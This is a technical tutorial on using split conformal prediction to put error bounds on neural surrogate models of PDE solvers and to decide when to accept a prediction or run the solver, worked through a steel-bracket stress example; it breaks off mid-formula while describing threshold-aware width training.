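# Using calibrated error bounds to decide when a learned surrogate can replace a numerical solver

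## Solvers, surrogates and the decision between them

A numerical solver is a program that computes an approximate solution to the equations governing a physical system, such as those for the stress in a loaded part or the flow of air around a car. A surrogate is a faster model, today usually a neural network, trained on past solver runs to predict the result of a new one. For each new case, an engineer who has both can use the surrogate's answer, which arrives almost at once but may be wrong, or run the slower solver. Calibrated error bounds provide a rule for making this choice. The engineer compares the surrogate's predictions with solver runs not used in its training, uses the errors to calculate a bound on the error in a new case, and runs the solver only when that bound is too loose to answer the question at hand.

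### What a solver does and why a run is costly

Most of these equations are partial differential equations, which describe how a quantity varies over space and time. For realistic shapes they are too complex to solve by hand and require numerical solutions, as Roy explains in the encyclopedia entry *Verification*. The solver divides the object into a mesh of small cells and replaces the equations with algebraic relations between neighbouring cells. The resulting system may have millions of unknowns. The solver usually solves it by starting from a guess and correcting that guess repeatedly until the corrections become negligible.

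Both steps leave an error that more computing can shrink. *Compute-optimal data scaling for neural surrogates via multi-fidelity training* (Setinek, Paischer and colleagues, 2026) separates the discretisation error, which comes from the finite mesh, from the error of stopping the iterations early. The iteration error falls exponentially with the number of iterations, but the discretisation error falls only as a power of the mesh resolution. In three dimensions, halving the cell width multiplies the number of cells by eight. If the error shrinks with the square of the cell width, this cuts the error to a quarter, and the reduction is often smaller on the irregular meshes that real shapes need.

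Huang and Stuart (2026), in *Cost-Accuracy Trade-offs*, studied the steady flow of air around six car designs. They took a long run on a fine mesh as the reference and compared it with runs that used less compute.

| Run | Mean number of cells | Iterations | Processor cores | Mean time | Difference from reference in surface pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 22.4 million | 7,000 | 256 | 6,444 s | – |
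| Same mesh, stopped early | 22.4 million | 2,000 | 256 | 1,860 s | 12% |
| Medium mesh | 3.0 million | 1,000 | 32 | 922 s | 18% |
| Small mesh | 0.44 million | 1,000 | 4 | 547 s | 26% |

The reference run comes to roughly 460 core-hours for a single car. A design study may need thousands of cars.

### How a surrogate takes the solver's place

Training a surrogate begins with inputs and the solver's outputs for them. The modeller then fixes the model's size and structure and adjusts its parameters to minimise the mismatch between its outputs and the training data (Jakeman, Barba and colleagues, 2025, *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning*). The simplest surrogates predict one number from a few design dimensions. Neural operators are networks that take a whole function as input, such as the shape of a car's surface, and return another function, such as the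 pressure at every point on it. Because they approximate a map between functions rather than fixed-length lists, they carry over to other mesh resolutions more easily than ordinary networks do.

Tan, Rangwala and Maddix (2026), in *Threshold-Aware Conformal Routing*, put typical solver runs at minutes to days and surrogate predictions at milliseconds to seconds. That comparison leaves out accuracy and the compute used for the training runs. Setinek and colleagues note that generating the data often takes more compute than training the network. Huang and Stuart trained a neural operator on 4,000 car designs, and its surface pressures were off by 12% to 13.5% on average, about as much as those from a solver run they had stopped early. On all three of their test problems, the neural operators were faster than the solvers at low to moderate accuracy. At high accuracy the solvers were faster,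 even when the compute used for training was not counted.

The 12% average also includes a long tail of cases with much larger errors. The worst car in the test set was a tall vehicle with sharp pressure changes over the hood, and the network returned a pressure map for it as it did for every other car. The engineer could not check that map by substituting it into the flow equations, because the network predicts only the pressure on the surface, not the flow of the air around it. Huang and Stuart conclude that dependable use will require indicators that identify questionable predictions so that they can be sent to a solver.

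### A running example

In this invented example, an engineer screens designs for a steel bracket, each described by a short list of dimensions. Her decision depends on one number, called the *quantity of interest*, which here is the peak stress under a fixed load. A design passes if its peak stress is at most 250 megapascals (MPa), about where ordinary structural steel begins to deform permanently. The solver takes one hour per design.

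She draws 1,199 designs at random from the range of dimensions she means to screen and runs the solver on all of them, which takes one machine 50 days. She trains the surrogate on 1,000 of the runs. The other 199 are her *calibration set*, which she uses only to measure the surrogate's errors. (Engineers also call it calibration when they tune a model's physical inputs to match measurements, which is a different operation.) She wants an error bound that holds for 95% of designs. She chose 199 because the method uses the number of calibration cases plus one, and 95% of 200 is a whole number.

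### Three errors between a prediction and reality

Suppose that for one bracket the surrogate predicts a stress of 231 MPa and the solver computes 238 MPa. An exact solution of the same equations, which nobody has, would give 241 MPa. A gauge on the finished bracket reads 252 MPa, which exceeds the limit even though the computed values are within it. The surrogate differs from the solver by 7 MPa. The solver differs from the exact solution by 3 MPa because its mesh is finite and its iterations stopped. The exact solution differs from the measurement by 11 MPa, perhaps because the load was not quite as assumed or because a weld left stress in the metal.

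Engineering has separate names for the checks on the last two gaps. Verification, in the words of Jakeman and colleagues, is "solving the equations correctly", and validation is "solving the correct equations". Calibration on solver runs does neither. It bounds the 7 MPa and has no bearing on the 3 or the 11, because the answers in the calibration set are the solver's own. *From random patterns to nanophotonic structures* (2026), on a surrogate for electromagnetic fields, sets out the relation as an inequality:

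|surrogate − exact| ≤ |surrogate − solver| + |solver − exact|

The paper reports errors for the first term on the right but not for the second. A surrogate may well be closer to the solver than the solver is to the exact solution.

*The Symbol of the Surrogate* (Patel, 2026) shows how much the two terms can differ. The test problem was a wave pattern that, in the exact solution, moves at constant speed without changing shape. Patel trained identical networks on data from two solvers, one that damps short waves and one that makes them lag. Over the shorter half of the wavelengths that the grid can represent, the damping solver keeps on average 39.5% of the true amplitude in a single step. The network trained on it also kept 39.5%, and it matched that solver's data with a mean squared error of about 10⁻⁷. This network would have looked nearly perfect on a calibration set from the same solver.

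Errors in the solver's equations also carry over to the surrogate. In *Verifying the Outputs of PDE Solvers*, Dovelos (2026) planted five one-line bugs in a correct solver for the electric field around a heart-ablation electrode. All five versions passed the usual test of a solver, converging to a stable answer as the mesh became finer, and one was wrong by only 0.2%. A surrogate trained and calibrated on any of them would reproduce the bug, and its error bounds would still look excellent.

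How much each gap matters depends on the problem, and few studies measure all of them. Kirsch, Rider and Fathi (2024), in *Credibility Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Surrogate Model Predictions*, measured them for a standard aircraft wing section. Their network reproduced the solver's lift coefficient to within about 0.0006 and its drag coefficient to within about 0.0002 (root-mean-square errors on held-out runs). Mesh refinement suggested that the solver's numerical uncertainty was mostly below 0.01 for lift and 0.001 for drag. Against experimental data, the relative error stayed below 20% over most of the range, with exceptions mainly for lift near zero angle of attack, where the lift is small. The surrogate's error closely followed the solver's, so most of it came from the parent simulation. At some angles the surrogate was closer to the experiment than the solver was. Because the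 separate errors can cancel, their sum is only an upper bound on the total error.

An engineer therefore needs separate evidence of the solver's accuracy. If she trusts it to within 3 MPa, she can add 3 MPa to the surrogate's bound, but calibration cannot give her that figure. *Structure-Aware Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification for Neural Operator PDE Surrogates* (2026) says that its method does not model the reference solver's numerical errors, and recommends using the method to flag cases that need more simulation while keeping the established checks. From here on, the solver's answer counts as correct.

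### What the user wants to know

Some users need the value itself, such as an engineer who will use the peak stress to calculate the bracket's fatigue life. The engineer wants the stress to within some *tolerance* ε, say 10 MPa, whatever its size. A bound of ±8 MPa is good enough, but ±15 MPa is not.

For screening, she only needs to know which side of the limit the true value is on. A prediction of 120 MPa that might be off by 60 is enough to tell her, but a prediction of 245 MPa that might be off by 8 is not. Tan and colleagues base their method on this difference, so a narrow interval close to the limit can require a solver run when a much wider one farther away does not.

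The most demanding request is for a whole field, such as the stress at every point of the bracket, which an engineer wants when trying to understand where and why it cracks. A small average error over a field is weak evidence here. Duraisamy (2026) explains in *Predictivity and Utility of Neural Surrogates of Multiscale PDEs* that stresses and fluxes depend on how steeply a field changes, and that taking the slope magnifies fine ripples. If a displacement varies as a single smooth wave across the part, and the error has twenty ripples over the same length at 1% of the wave's height, the displacement is still right to 1% but its slope, which sets the stress, is off by 20%. Neural networks are prone to this sort of error because training fits the smooth components first. In one of Duraisamy's tests, a component with fifteen waves took 158 times as many training steps to fit as a component of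 equal height with one wave.

An error bound on a field may apply to each cell separately rather than to the whole field. *Uncertainty Quantification of Surrogate Models using Conformal Prediction* (Gopakumar, Gray and colleagues, 2024) calibrates an interval for each output cell, for outputs with more than 20 million values. At 95% coverage per cell, a field of that size may have a million cells outside their intervals on average. Covering every cell at once requires a different, wider bound.

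### Coverage, exchangeability and the decision

The error bounds come mostly from *conformal prediction*, which assigns each calibration case a *score* for the surrogate's error and uses the ranked scores to put an interval around each new prediction. *Coverage* is the probability that the interval contains the solver's answer. A 95% target means that if the engineer repeated the whole exercise many times, each time with a fresh calibration set and a fresh design, the interval would contain the solver's peak stress in at least 95% of the repetitions. This is *marginal coverage*, an average over all designs. Coverage for one kind of design, such as thin brackets, is *conditional coverage*, and it can be lower than 95%.

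The guarantee holds even for a poor surrogate, though the intervals will be wide. It requires *exchangeability*, which means that reordering the new case and the calibration cases must leave their joint probability distribution unchanged. Gopakumar and colleagues point out that this is a weaker condition than requiring the cases to be independent and drawn from the same distribution. The engineer satisfies it as long as she draws the designs to be screened from the same range, in the same random way, as the 199 calibration cases. She no longer does if an optimiser starts proposing designs that push towards some extreme.

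Her queries are also separate, so a wrong prediction for one bracket does not affect the next. But when a program calls a surrogate at every step of a simulation and feeds each output back in as the next input, an error in one step can affect later ones. Huang and Stuart found that low error over one step did not guarantee accuracy over thirty. Systems such as *ANCHOR* (2025), which switches to the solver in mid-simulation when an estimate of the accumulated error passes a threshold, need other tools.

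For separate queries, the engineer has a simple choice. She can *accept* a case, which means using the surrogate's answer without running the solver, or *defer* it, which means sending it to the solver. The rule that decides between them is the *gate*, and the fraction of cases sent to the solver is the *deferral rate*. Suppose the limit is 250 MPa. If the surrogate's interval for a bracket runs from 165 to 195 MPa, the whole interval is below the limit, so she passes the bracket without running the solver. If it runs from 285 to 315 MPa, the whole interval is above the limit, so she rejects the bracket, also without running the solver. If it runs from 235 to 265 MPa, it contains the limit, so she runs the solver, which takes an hour.

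This gate can accept a wrong verdict only when the interval does not contain the solver's value. With 95% coverage, on average at most 5% of all the designs she screens should be accepted with a wrong verdict. The *accepted-case error rate*, the share of wrong verdicts among accepted designs, can be higher because it leaves deferred designs out of the total.

Tan and colleagues tried the rule on a problem much like hers, with 2,000 synthetic beams and a surrogate for the logarithm of peak stress. They set the coverage target at 90% and used an interval of the same width for every beam. The gate deferred 9.4% of the test beams and accepted a wrong verdict on 0.2%. That is far below the 10% that the guarantee allows, partly because a stress outside its interval is often still on the predicted side of the limit.

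## Turning calibration errors into an error bound

*Split conformal prediction*, named for the split between training runs and calibration runs, turns the engineer's 199 calibration runs into an error bound for new brackets. The calculation is one subtraction per run, a sort and a look-up, so almost all the computing time is the 199 hours spent running the solver.

### One bound from 199 errors

She first chooses a score. The simplest is the absolute difference between the surrogate's peak stress and the solver's, so a design with a prediction of 231 MPa and a solver value of 238 MPa scores 7. She computes this for all 199 calibration designs and sorts the scores from smallest to largest. Then she sets α, the share of cases in which she will put up with a bound that turns out too small, to 0.05. Her bound is the score with rank

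k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where n is the number of calibration cases and the signs ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up to a whole number. Here k is 200 × 0.95 = 190. Suppose the 190th score is 12 MPa. The interval for any new design is then the surrogate's prediction plus or minus 12 MPa, so a prediction of 231 MPa gives an interval from 219 to 243.

The "+ 1" corrects for the finite size of the calibration set. Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues work out the coverage without it in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025). With 100 calibration cases and a 90% target, the bound would then be the 90th smallest error, which has an average coverage of 90/101, or 89.1%. The "+ 1" raises the bound to the 91st smallest error, which has an average coverage of 90.1%. If the formula gives a rank higher than the number of calibration cases, no finite bound guarantees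 the target coverage. A 95% bound therefore needs at least 19 calibration cases, and a 99% bound at least 99.

The engineer must choose the surrogate and the score before she looks at the calibration runs. If she trained the surrogate on those runs, its errors would be smaller on them than on new designs, and the bound would be too tight.

### Why the coverage is 95%

Suppose the engineer also runs the solver on the new design, which gives her a 200th score. Under exchangeability every ordering of the 200 scores is equally likely, so if no two scores are equal, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 200. Her interval contains the solver's value exactly when the new score is at most 12 MPa, the 190th smallest calibration score. This happens exactly when fewer than 190 calibration scores lie below the new one, which puts its rank at 190 or lower. The chance of that is 190/200,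 or 95%.

For other values of n and α, the coverage is k/(n + 1), which is between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). Ties between scores can only raise the coverage.

The argument uses only the ranks of the errors, so it needs no assumption about their distribution or how the surrogate works. A surrogate that predicted 200 MPa for every design would also get 95% coverage, perhaps with a bound of 90 MPa.

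### Coverage differs from one calibration set to the next

The 95% is an average over calibration sets as well as over designs. Once the engineer has her 12 MPa bound, its true coverage is the fixed share of all possible designs with an error of at most 12 MPa. That share could be 93% or 97%. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains that repeating the procedure with a new calibration set gives a different coverage, even with unlimited test cases to measure it on.

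The spread can be calculated from the share of all designs that score no higher than each calibration score. If the designs are independent draws and the scores vary continuously, these shares behave like uniform random numbers between 0 and 1. The true coverage is the share for the 190th smallest score (k = 190), so it behaves like the 190th smallest of 199 such numbers (n = 199). It therefore follows the distribution Beta(k, n + 1 − k), which Vovk introduced into conformal prediction in 2012, according to *Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (2026).

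For the engineer, true coverage follows a Beta(190, 10) distribution with a mean of 95%. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives its variance as α(1 − α)/(n + 2), so the standard deviation here is 1.5 percentage points. About 46% of calibration sets of this size give a true coverage below 95%, and one in twenty gives less than about 92%. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) explains that the standard guarantee controls only the mean of this distribution, while the lower tail determines how often a user draws a bad calibration set. Halving the standard deviation takes four times as many calibration cases, which for the engineer means about 600 more runs, or 25 days on one machine.

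She cannot observe the true coverage directly. If she checks her bound on 200 more designs, the random choice of those designs adds about as much scatter again, so a measured coverage of 93% would not indicate a problem.

Coverage averaged over many calibration sets is little help to an engineer who calibrates once and then screens thousands of designs. Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues instead let the user choose a minimum coverage and a confidence level, and use the Beta distribution to find the lowest rank for which the true coverage reaches that minimum with that confidence. In their example, with 100 calibration cases and a 90% target, nearly half of the bounds from the standard rule have a true coverage below 90%, and about a tenth have one below 86%. Their rule shifts the whole distribution of true coverage upwards.

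If the engineer wants to be 95% confident that her coverage is at least 95%, she must take the 195th score instead of the 190th. If that score is 15 MPa, every bound becomes 3 MPa wider. She also needs at least 59 calibration cases to get a finite bound, compared with 19 under the standard rule. The same calculation works on an existing bound. For her 12 MPa bound, she can claim about 92% coverage with 95% confidence.

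The two rules converge as the calibration set grows. Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues think their rule is most useful for setting separate bounds for separate regions, such as different parts of an aircraft, where each region may have only a few dozen calibration cases. Their rule gives wider intervals, and we can't know how much wider until we see the largest scores.

### Wider bounds for harder cases

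A bound of 12 MPa on every design is no use to an engineer who needs the stress to within 10 MPa, because every design fails her tolerance. Yet the surrogate may be accurate to 3 MPa on thick, plain brackets and wrong by 30 MPa on thin ones with a sharp corner. To tell them apart she needs an estimate of difficulty, σ(x), for each design x. She divides each error by it to get a scaled score:

score = |solver − surrogate| / σ(x)

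She ranks the scaled scores as before and calls the 190th one q. The interval for a new design is the prediction plus or minus q × σ(x). If q is 2.4, a design with σ = 2 gets ±4.8 MPa, which is within her tolerance, and one with σ = 9 gets ±21.6 MPa.

One common source of σ is an ensemble, a set of surrogates trained from different random starting points. The standard deviation of their predictions is large where the training data constrain those predictions poorly. Dropout imitates an ensemble with a single network by making several predictions, each with a random selection of units switched off. Another approach is to train a second network to predict the size of the first one's errors, which requires solver runs not used for training the first network or for calibration.

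Quantile regression trains one model to predict a low percentile of the solver's answer, such as the 5th, and another to predict a high one, such as the 95th. The score is how far the solver's answer falls outside this band, and is negative when the answer lies inside. Moving both ends outward by the ranked score widens a band that was too narrow, and a negative score tightens one that was too wide. Other scores measure how far a prediction violates the governing equations, so they need no solver runs.

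The coverage holds even if σ is unrelated to the surrogate's error. Once the engineer has fixed the formula or network that produces σ, the rank argument applies to the scaled score unchanged. She could set σ from the last digit of the part number and still cover 95% of designs, but her intervals would be needlessly wide, and a narrow interval would not indicate a more accurate prediction.

Gopakumar and colleagues show that calibration can correct uncertainty bands that are too narrow or too wide. They trained a network to predict waves spreading over a surface and used dropout to estimate its uncertainty. The raw dropout band was meant to contain 90% of the solver's values but contained only 4.45%. After calibration, it contained 90.30%. In a simpler test on the one-dimensional Poisson equation, the raw band from quantile regression contained 94.61% of the values, and the calibrated band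 contained 90.01%.

Scaling does not always give tighter bounds. On the wave problem, the average width (in normalised units) was 0.012 with dropout, 0.013 with the plain absolute error and 0.132 with quantile regression. Across most of the experiments, the plain absolute error gave the tightest intervals, with the scaled score a close second. Average width is a weak criterion for a gate, though, because a constant bound has the same width for every case, even if it is slightly tighter on average. With a scaled bound, the gate can accept the easy cases and defer the rest.

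### Bounds for whole fields

When the surrogate predicts a whole field, an engineer must decide what "95% coverage" means. Researchers have calibrated at least four versions of coverage, which differ in how much of the field must lie inside the bound.

The weakest guarantee comes from the cell-by-cell intervals of Gopakumar and colleagues, which are computed by ranking each cell's scores separately. For their largest weather model and a 90% target, the intervals covered 91.09% of the values, and the calibration took 229 seconds on a laptop. This guarantee is of little use for judging a single forecast. Errors in neighbouring cells tend to occur together, so even with 90% coverage in every cell, nine out of ten forecasts could lie entirely inside their intervals and the tenth entirely outside.

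#### Covering a share of the points

*Calibrated Uncertainty Quantification for Operator Learning via Conformal Prediction* (Ma, Azizzadenesheli and Anandkumar, 2024) puts the guarantee on each field instead. The user chooses what share of the points should lie inside the band and in what share of cases, for example at least 96% of the points in at least 98% of cases. A second network predicts the size of the error at every point. For each calibration case, the method divides the actual error at each point by the predicted error and takes a high percentile of these ratios as the score. Ranking the scores gives one factor, which multiplies the predicted error everywhere. Because each case has a single score, the rank argument works as it does for a single stress.

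They tested the method on the pressure over car bodies, with 500 training cars and 3,586 points on each surface. With the targets above, 98.2% of the test cars met the 96% requirement. Only 18.9% did with a dropout band, and 94.6% did with a band from the Laplace approximation, which estimates how far the weights in the network's last layer could vary and still fit the data. The calibrated band was about 4.5 times as wide as the dropout band. These differences mostly reflect calibration, since the other two bands were uncalibrated and calibrating them would have corrected their coverage too.

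Ma and colleagues added a safety margin for the finite number of points so that the guarantee would hold for the whole continuous surface. On the cars, the margin raises the required share of points from 96% to more than 98%. Stent and Boullé (2026), in *Conformal Uncertainty Quantification Guarantees for Neural Operators*, point out that this margin assumes randomly placed points, whereas most surrogates work on a regular grid. They leave it out and state the guarantee for the grid itself. They tested both versions on flow through a porous medium, requiring the band to cover 90% of the points in 90% of cases. The band with the margin was 2.37 times as wide as theirs on a 12 × 12 grid and 1.16 times as wide on an 84 × 84 grid. On a 60 × 60 grid, the band with the margin had a coverage of about 98%, far above the 90% target, while the coverage of their band closely followed the Beta distribution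 over 3,000 random splits of the calibration and test cases.

Their guarantee applies only to the grid used for calibration. When they calibrated on a coarse grid and ran the same networks directly on a finer one, coverage fell to zero for both methods at every coarse resolution they tried. An engineer who refines the output grid therefore has to calibrate again.

#### Covering every point

A crack can start at a single point, so an engineer may need the band to hold everywhere. A crude way to ensure this is to make each value's failure rate so small that the rates add up to 5%, but a field with 40,960 values then needs more than 800,000 calibration runs to get a finite bound. Using the largest scaled error in the field as the score avoids this problem. If that error is at most q, so are all the others, and the whole field lies inside the band. The number of values affects the width of the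 band but not the number of runs needed.

Wang, Gang and Deng (2026) used this score in *Operator learning for the 2D incompressible Navier-Stokes equations*, on a swirling two-dimensional flow with 40,960 output values. They had 800 runs for training, 200 for calibration and 200 for testing. To get their own σ, they trained a second copy of the network on slightly noisy data and measured where the two copies disagreed. They compared this σ with other scales at a 96% target, averaging over 1,000 reshuffles of the calibration and test runs.

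| Source of σ | Fields wholly inside the band | Average half-width |
|---|---|---|
| Second copy trained on noisy data | 96.01% | 3.79 |
| None (same width everywhere) | 96.04% | 4.19 |
| Laplace approximation | 95.97% | 4.40 |
| Dropout | 95.95% | 8.53 |
| Network trained to predict the error | 96.13% | 16.78 |

All five bands have the right coverage, but three of the four scales made the band wider than using no scale. The network trained to predict the error did worst, partly because it needs its own data, which left only 400 runs for the surrogate. Ma and colleagues had also designed it to cover a share of the points, which allows a few to fall outside the band.

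The largest-error score is sensitive to places where σ is close to zero, because dividing by a tiny number turns a modest error into a huge ratio. Wang and colleagues therefore average σ over a neighbourhood of 15 × 15 cells and set a minimum value for it. Without the averaging, the half-width rose from 3.79 to 83.6, and without either step it rose to about 200,000. Coverage stayed near 96% in all three cases, so checking coverage alone would not reveal the problem.

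A band also ignores the correlation between errors at different points. If the surrogate is too high at one point, it is usually too high at neighbouring points, yet a band allows an error that jumps from its upper edge to its lower edge between neighbours. Gray, Gopakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteed prediction sets for functional surrogate models*, build a set that excludes most such combinations. They find the main patterns in the surrogate's errors, describe each error by the strength of these patterns, and draw a tilted box around the results. They then shrink the box towards its centre, score each calibration case by the box's size when the case falls outside it, and use the ranked scores to choose the final size.

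For a surrogate of Burgers' equation, a simple model of a steepening wave, they used 1,025 runs to find the patterns and 500 to calibrate. At a 90% target, two versions of the set covered 88.57% and 91.41% of 503 test functions, and a band scaled by the typical error at each point covered 89.36%. With calibration and test sets of this size, coverage normally varies by about two percentage points. They measured size by the average area of two-dimensional projections, and by that measure the two versions of the set were 21 and 14 times smaller than the band.

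Gray and colleagues also put limits on the minor patterns, drawn around the same calibration errors that they rank. A new error can fall outside these limits, and the rank argument behind the guarantee does not allow for this, so the measured coverage is better evidence here than the proof. The method also needs many more solver runs than a plain calibration, because finding the patterns takes extra runs.

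#### Covering the function between the grid points

All of these guarantees concern values on a grid. Patel and Tewari (2026), in *Distribution-Free Robust Predict-Then-Optimize in Function Spaces*, bound the error of the complete function, including detail too fine for the solver data to show. They write the function as a sum of waves, of which the data contain only those up to some frequency N. The score is the squared size of the error in these waves, measured with a Sobolev norm, which counts errors in a function's slopes as well as in its values. Ranking the scores gives q as usual. With probability at least 1 − α, the error of the complete function then satisfies

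‖surrogate − exact‖² ≤ q + B × N^(−2τ)

The second term enlarges the bound to account for the missing waves. B is an upper limit on the roughness of the exact solution for the given input. The error norm counts τ fewer orders of derivative than the roughness norm, where τ is at least 1. With τ = 1, doubling N cuts the term to a quarter. A larger τ makes the term shrink faster but leaves fewer orders of derivative in the error norm.

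The hard part is finding B. For some equations, including those for steady heat conduction, classical theory gives B as a constant times the squared size of the source term, but the user must know that constant. The theorem also assumes that the domain repeats periodically, which is true of few engineering parts, and that the solver data are exact for the waves they contain. The resulting bound is a single number for the total error, so an engineer cannot use it to find where on the bracket the surrogate is likely to be wrong.

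## Rules for accepting a prediction or calling the solver

An engineer with a calibrated interval still needs a rule for deciding whether to accept the prediction or call the solver. The rule depends on whether she wants the stress value or only a pass-or-fail result.

### Comparing the width with a tolerance

Under the *width rule*, the engineer accepts a prediction when the half-width of its interval is at most the tolerance ε, and otherwise runs the solver. With her constant bound of 12 MPa, she accepts every design at ε = 15 MPa and none at ε = 10 MPa. To accept some designs and not others, she needs a width that depends on the design. With the scaled bound q × σ(x), q = 2.4 and ε = 10 MPa, she accepts every design with σ(x) below about 4.2.

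Suppose a user accepts the surrogate's prediction for a design only when the interval's half-width is at most ε. If the error of an accepted prediction is more than ε, it is also more than the half-width, so the solver's value lies outside the interval. With 95% coverage, the user therefore accepts an out-of-tolerance prediction for at most 5% of all the designs they screen, on average.

In *selective regression*, a model may decline to predict, and most methods decline when the true answer varies too much for the given input. *From Conformal Predictions to Confidence Regions* (2024) recounts a 2020 proof by Zaoui and colleagues that the best predictor abstains when the standard deviation of the answer, given the input, exceeds a threshold. This theory suits noisy measurements, but a solver normally returns the same stress every time for the same bracket. The standard deviation is then zero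 for every design, and all the error comes from the surrogate.

Sokol, Moniz and Chawla (2024), in *Conformalized Selective Regression*, similarly object that variance-based rules leave out the biases of the particular model. Their method abstains according to the width of the conformal interval, which depends on the model's errors on held-out data. They report that it did better than several established methods.

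Even after calibration, the width rule can accept too many predictions whose intervals miss the true value. Rubi and Katz (2026), in *Selective Prediction Intervals*, trained networks to output 95% intervals on 18 tabular prediction problems, such as concrete strength and diamond prices. They scored how well interval width identified failures, with 0.5 being chance and 1 perfect. Among intervals that contained the true value, width scored 0.72 at identifying the larger errors. It scored 0.38, worse than chance, at identifying intervals that missed the true value, because narrow intervals missed more often than wide ones. When a width rule accepted about 70% of cases, the typical miss rate among them was 11.3%, over twice the intended 5%.

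These intervals were not calibrated after training. Scaling them all by a single calibration factor would change how many miss the true value, but a rule based on width would still reject them in the same order. The danger for the engineer is a bracket whose σ(x) is 3 when it should be 9. She accepts it because its bound is ±7.2 MPa, but the error may be 20 MPa.

Rubi and Katz also trained a gate jointly with the intervals, penalising it for accepting intervals that miss. At the same acceptance rate, its typical miss rate was 5.4%, but the intervals it accepted were 9.3% wider. The gate helped least where errors were similar in size everywhere, and it has no finite-sample guarantee for the accepted cases.

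### Comparing the interval with a limit

Under the *limit rule*, used in the opening bracket example, the engineer accepts the surrogate's verdict when the whole interval lies on one side of the limit. With a half-width of 12 MPa and a limit of 250 MPa, she passes a bracket predicted at 230 MPa and runs the solver for any bracket predicted between 238 and 262 MPa, such as one at 243 MPa. The constant width that made the width rule useless works here because the distance from the prediction to the limit varies between designs.

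The proof that she rarely accepts a wrong verdict has three steps. In it, p is the prediction, s is the solver's value, h is the half-width and L is the limit.

1. She accepts only if the limit is outside the interval, so |p − L| > h.
2. The verdict is wrong only if p and s are on opposite sides of the limit. Then s is at least as far from p as the limit is, so |p − s| ≥ |p − L|.
3. If both hold, |p − s| > h, so the interval does not contain s.

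A wrong and accepted verdict therefore requires a miss, and

P(wrong and accepted) ≤ P(interval misses s) ≤ α.

Among 1,000 brackets with α = 0.05, she should expect at most 50 wrong verdicts from predictions she accepted without running the solver. The real number is usually much smaller, because an interval that misses the true stress leads to a wrong verdict only near the limit. For the bracket predicted at 230 MPa, the interval misses if the error exceeds 12 MPa in either direction, but the verdict is wrong only if the stress is more than 20 MPa higher than predicted.

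The deferral rate depends on how many designs are close to the limit as well as on the surrogate's accuracy. Tan and colleagues varied the limit for one surrogate that predicts wiring congestion in chip layouts. With constant-width error bounds and 90% coverage, the gate deferred 47.5% of layouts when the limit was the median of the training data, and 5.3% when it was the 95th percentile. An engineer who knows roughly where her designs fall relative to the limit can estimate her deferral rate before trying to make the surrogate more accurate.

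Many parts must meet several limits. If the bracket also has a maximum deflection, the engineer can calibrate a second interval and accept a pass only when both intervals are entirely within their limits. The two failure probabilities add, so using α = 0.025 for each keeps the total at or below 5% but makes the intervals wider.

### The two-sigma rule in structural reliability

Structural engineers used a version of the limit rule years before anyone applied conformal prediction to it. They want to estimate the probability that a structure fails when its loads, dimensions and material properties vary at random. The direct method runs the solver on a large number of random cases and counts the failures, which is impractical when each run takes an hour.

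Echard, Gayton and Lemaire (2011), in *AK-MCS*, replaced most of the runs with predictions from a Gaussian process. This is a surrogate that treats the solver's response as a random draw from a family of functions. For each design x it gives a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x), which is typically small close to past solver runs and grows away from them. Their method computes

U(x) = |μ(x) − L| / σ(x)

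which is the distance from the prediction to the limit, in standard deviations. A bracket with a mean of 244 MPa and a standard deviation of 4 has U = 1.5. One with a mean of 230 has U = 5, but only 1.3 if the standard deviation is 15.

The procedure starts with perhaps a few dozen solver runs. It fits the Gaussian process to them, computes U for the whole population, runs the solver on the case with the smallest U and refits. It repeats this until every remaining case has U of at least 2, meaning that its mean lies at least two standard deviations from the limit. Each solver call improves the surrogate, whereas a gate calibrated in the usual way leaves the surrogate fixed. An engineer who retrains on the deferred runs must calibrate the gate again.

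The condition U ≥ 2 is the limit rule for the interval μ ± 2σ. In split conformal prediction, the multiplier q is a ranked score from held-out errors, whereas in AK-MCS the 2 comes from the normal distribution. Under that distribution, a value predicted to be at least two standard deviations from the limit has at most a 2.28% chance of being on the other side. This assumes that the solver's response behaves like a draw from the chosen Gaussian process, with parameters that the procedure estimates from the same few runs. Sudret (2012), in *Meta-models for structural reliability and uncertainty quantification*, stresses that this probability describes the Gaussian process's uncertainty about the response, not the random variation in loads and materials. It does not measure how often the verdicts would be wrong over many designs.

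The rule can stop too early or too late. Moustapha, Marelli and Sudret (2021), in *Active learning for structural reliability*, call it extremely conservative. Every case in the population has to reach U = 2, so the procedure often makes more solver runs than it needs to estimate the failure probability. Some later methods stop when only a small share of cases still has U below 2.

When the Gaussian assumption is wrong, the procedure may instead stop too soon. *AK-MCS-C2* (Jaber, Chabridon and Mougeot, 2026) tested it on a function with many separate failure regions. It stopped after 409 evaluations with an estimated failure probability of 0.054, when the correct value was 0.073. The standard deviation had become very small around the regions the procedure had explored, so U was above 2 even in failure regions it had never found. On a vibration problem with a single connected boundary, the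 same rule came within 1.7% of the correct value.

Jaber and colleagues replace μ ± 2σ with conformal intervals, whose scores come from leaving out one solver run at a time. Their method runs the solver at the point with the widest interval that contains the limit. They tested a less cautious and a more cautious version. On the function with many failure regions, both came within 0.7% of the correct probability, using 525 and 541 evaluations. However, the method picks its solver runs near the limit, so they are no longer exchangeable with the population. On the vibration problem, the less cautious version's 90% intervals covered only 80%, while the more cautious version's covered about 90%.

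### Training the widths to suit the limit

When a prediction is far from the limit, even a wide interval stays on one side of it, so a narrower interval wouldn't change the decision. The coverage guarantee holds for any σ(x) fixed before calibration, so the engineer can choose one that gives narrow intervals near the limit and wider ones elsewhere. Tan and colleagues train a network to do this, in a method they call Threshold-Aware Conformal Routing.

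They first train the surrogate in the ordinary way. They then attach a small output that computes σ(x) from the surrogate's internal features, and continue training both with the loss

loss = prediction loss + λ × (width loss + μ × scale loss)

width loss = q̃ × average of (1 + β × w(x)) × σ(x)

w(x) = exp(−(prediction − limit)² / 2b²)

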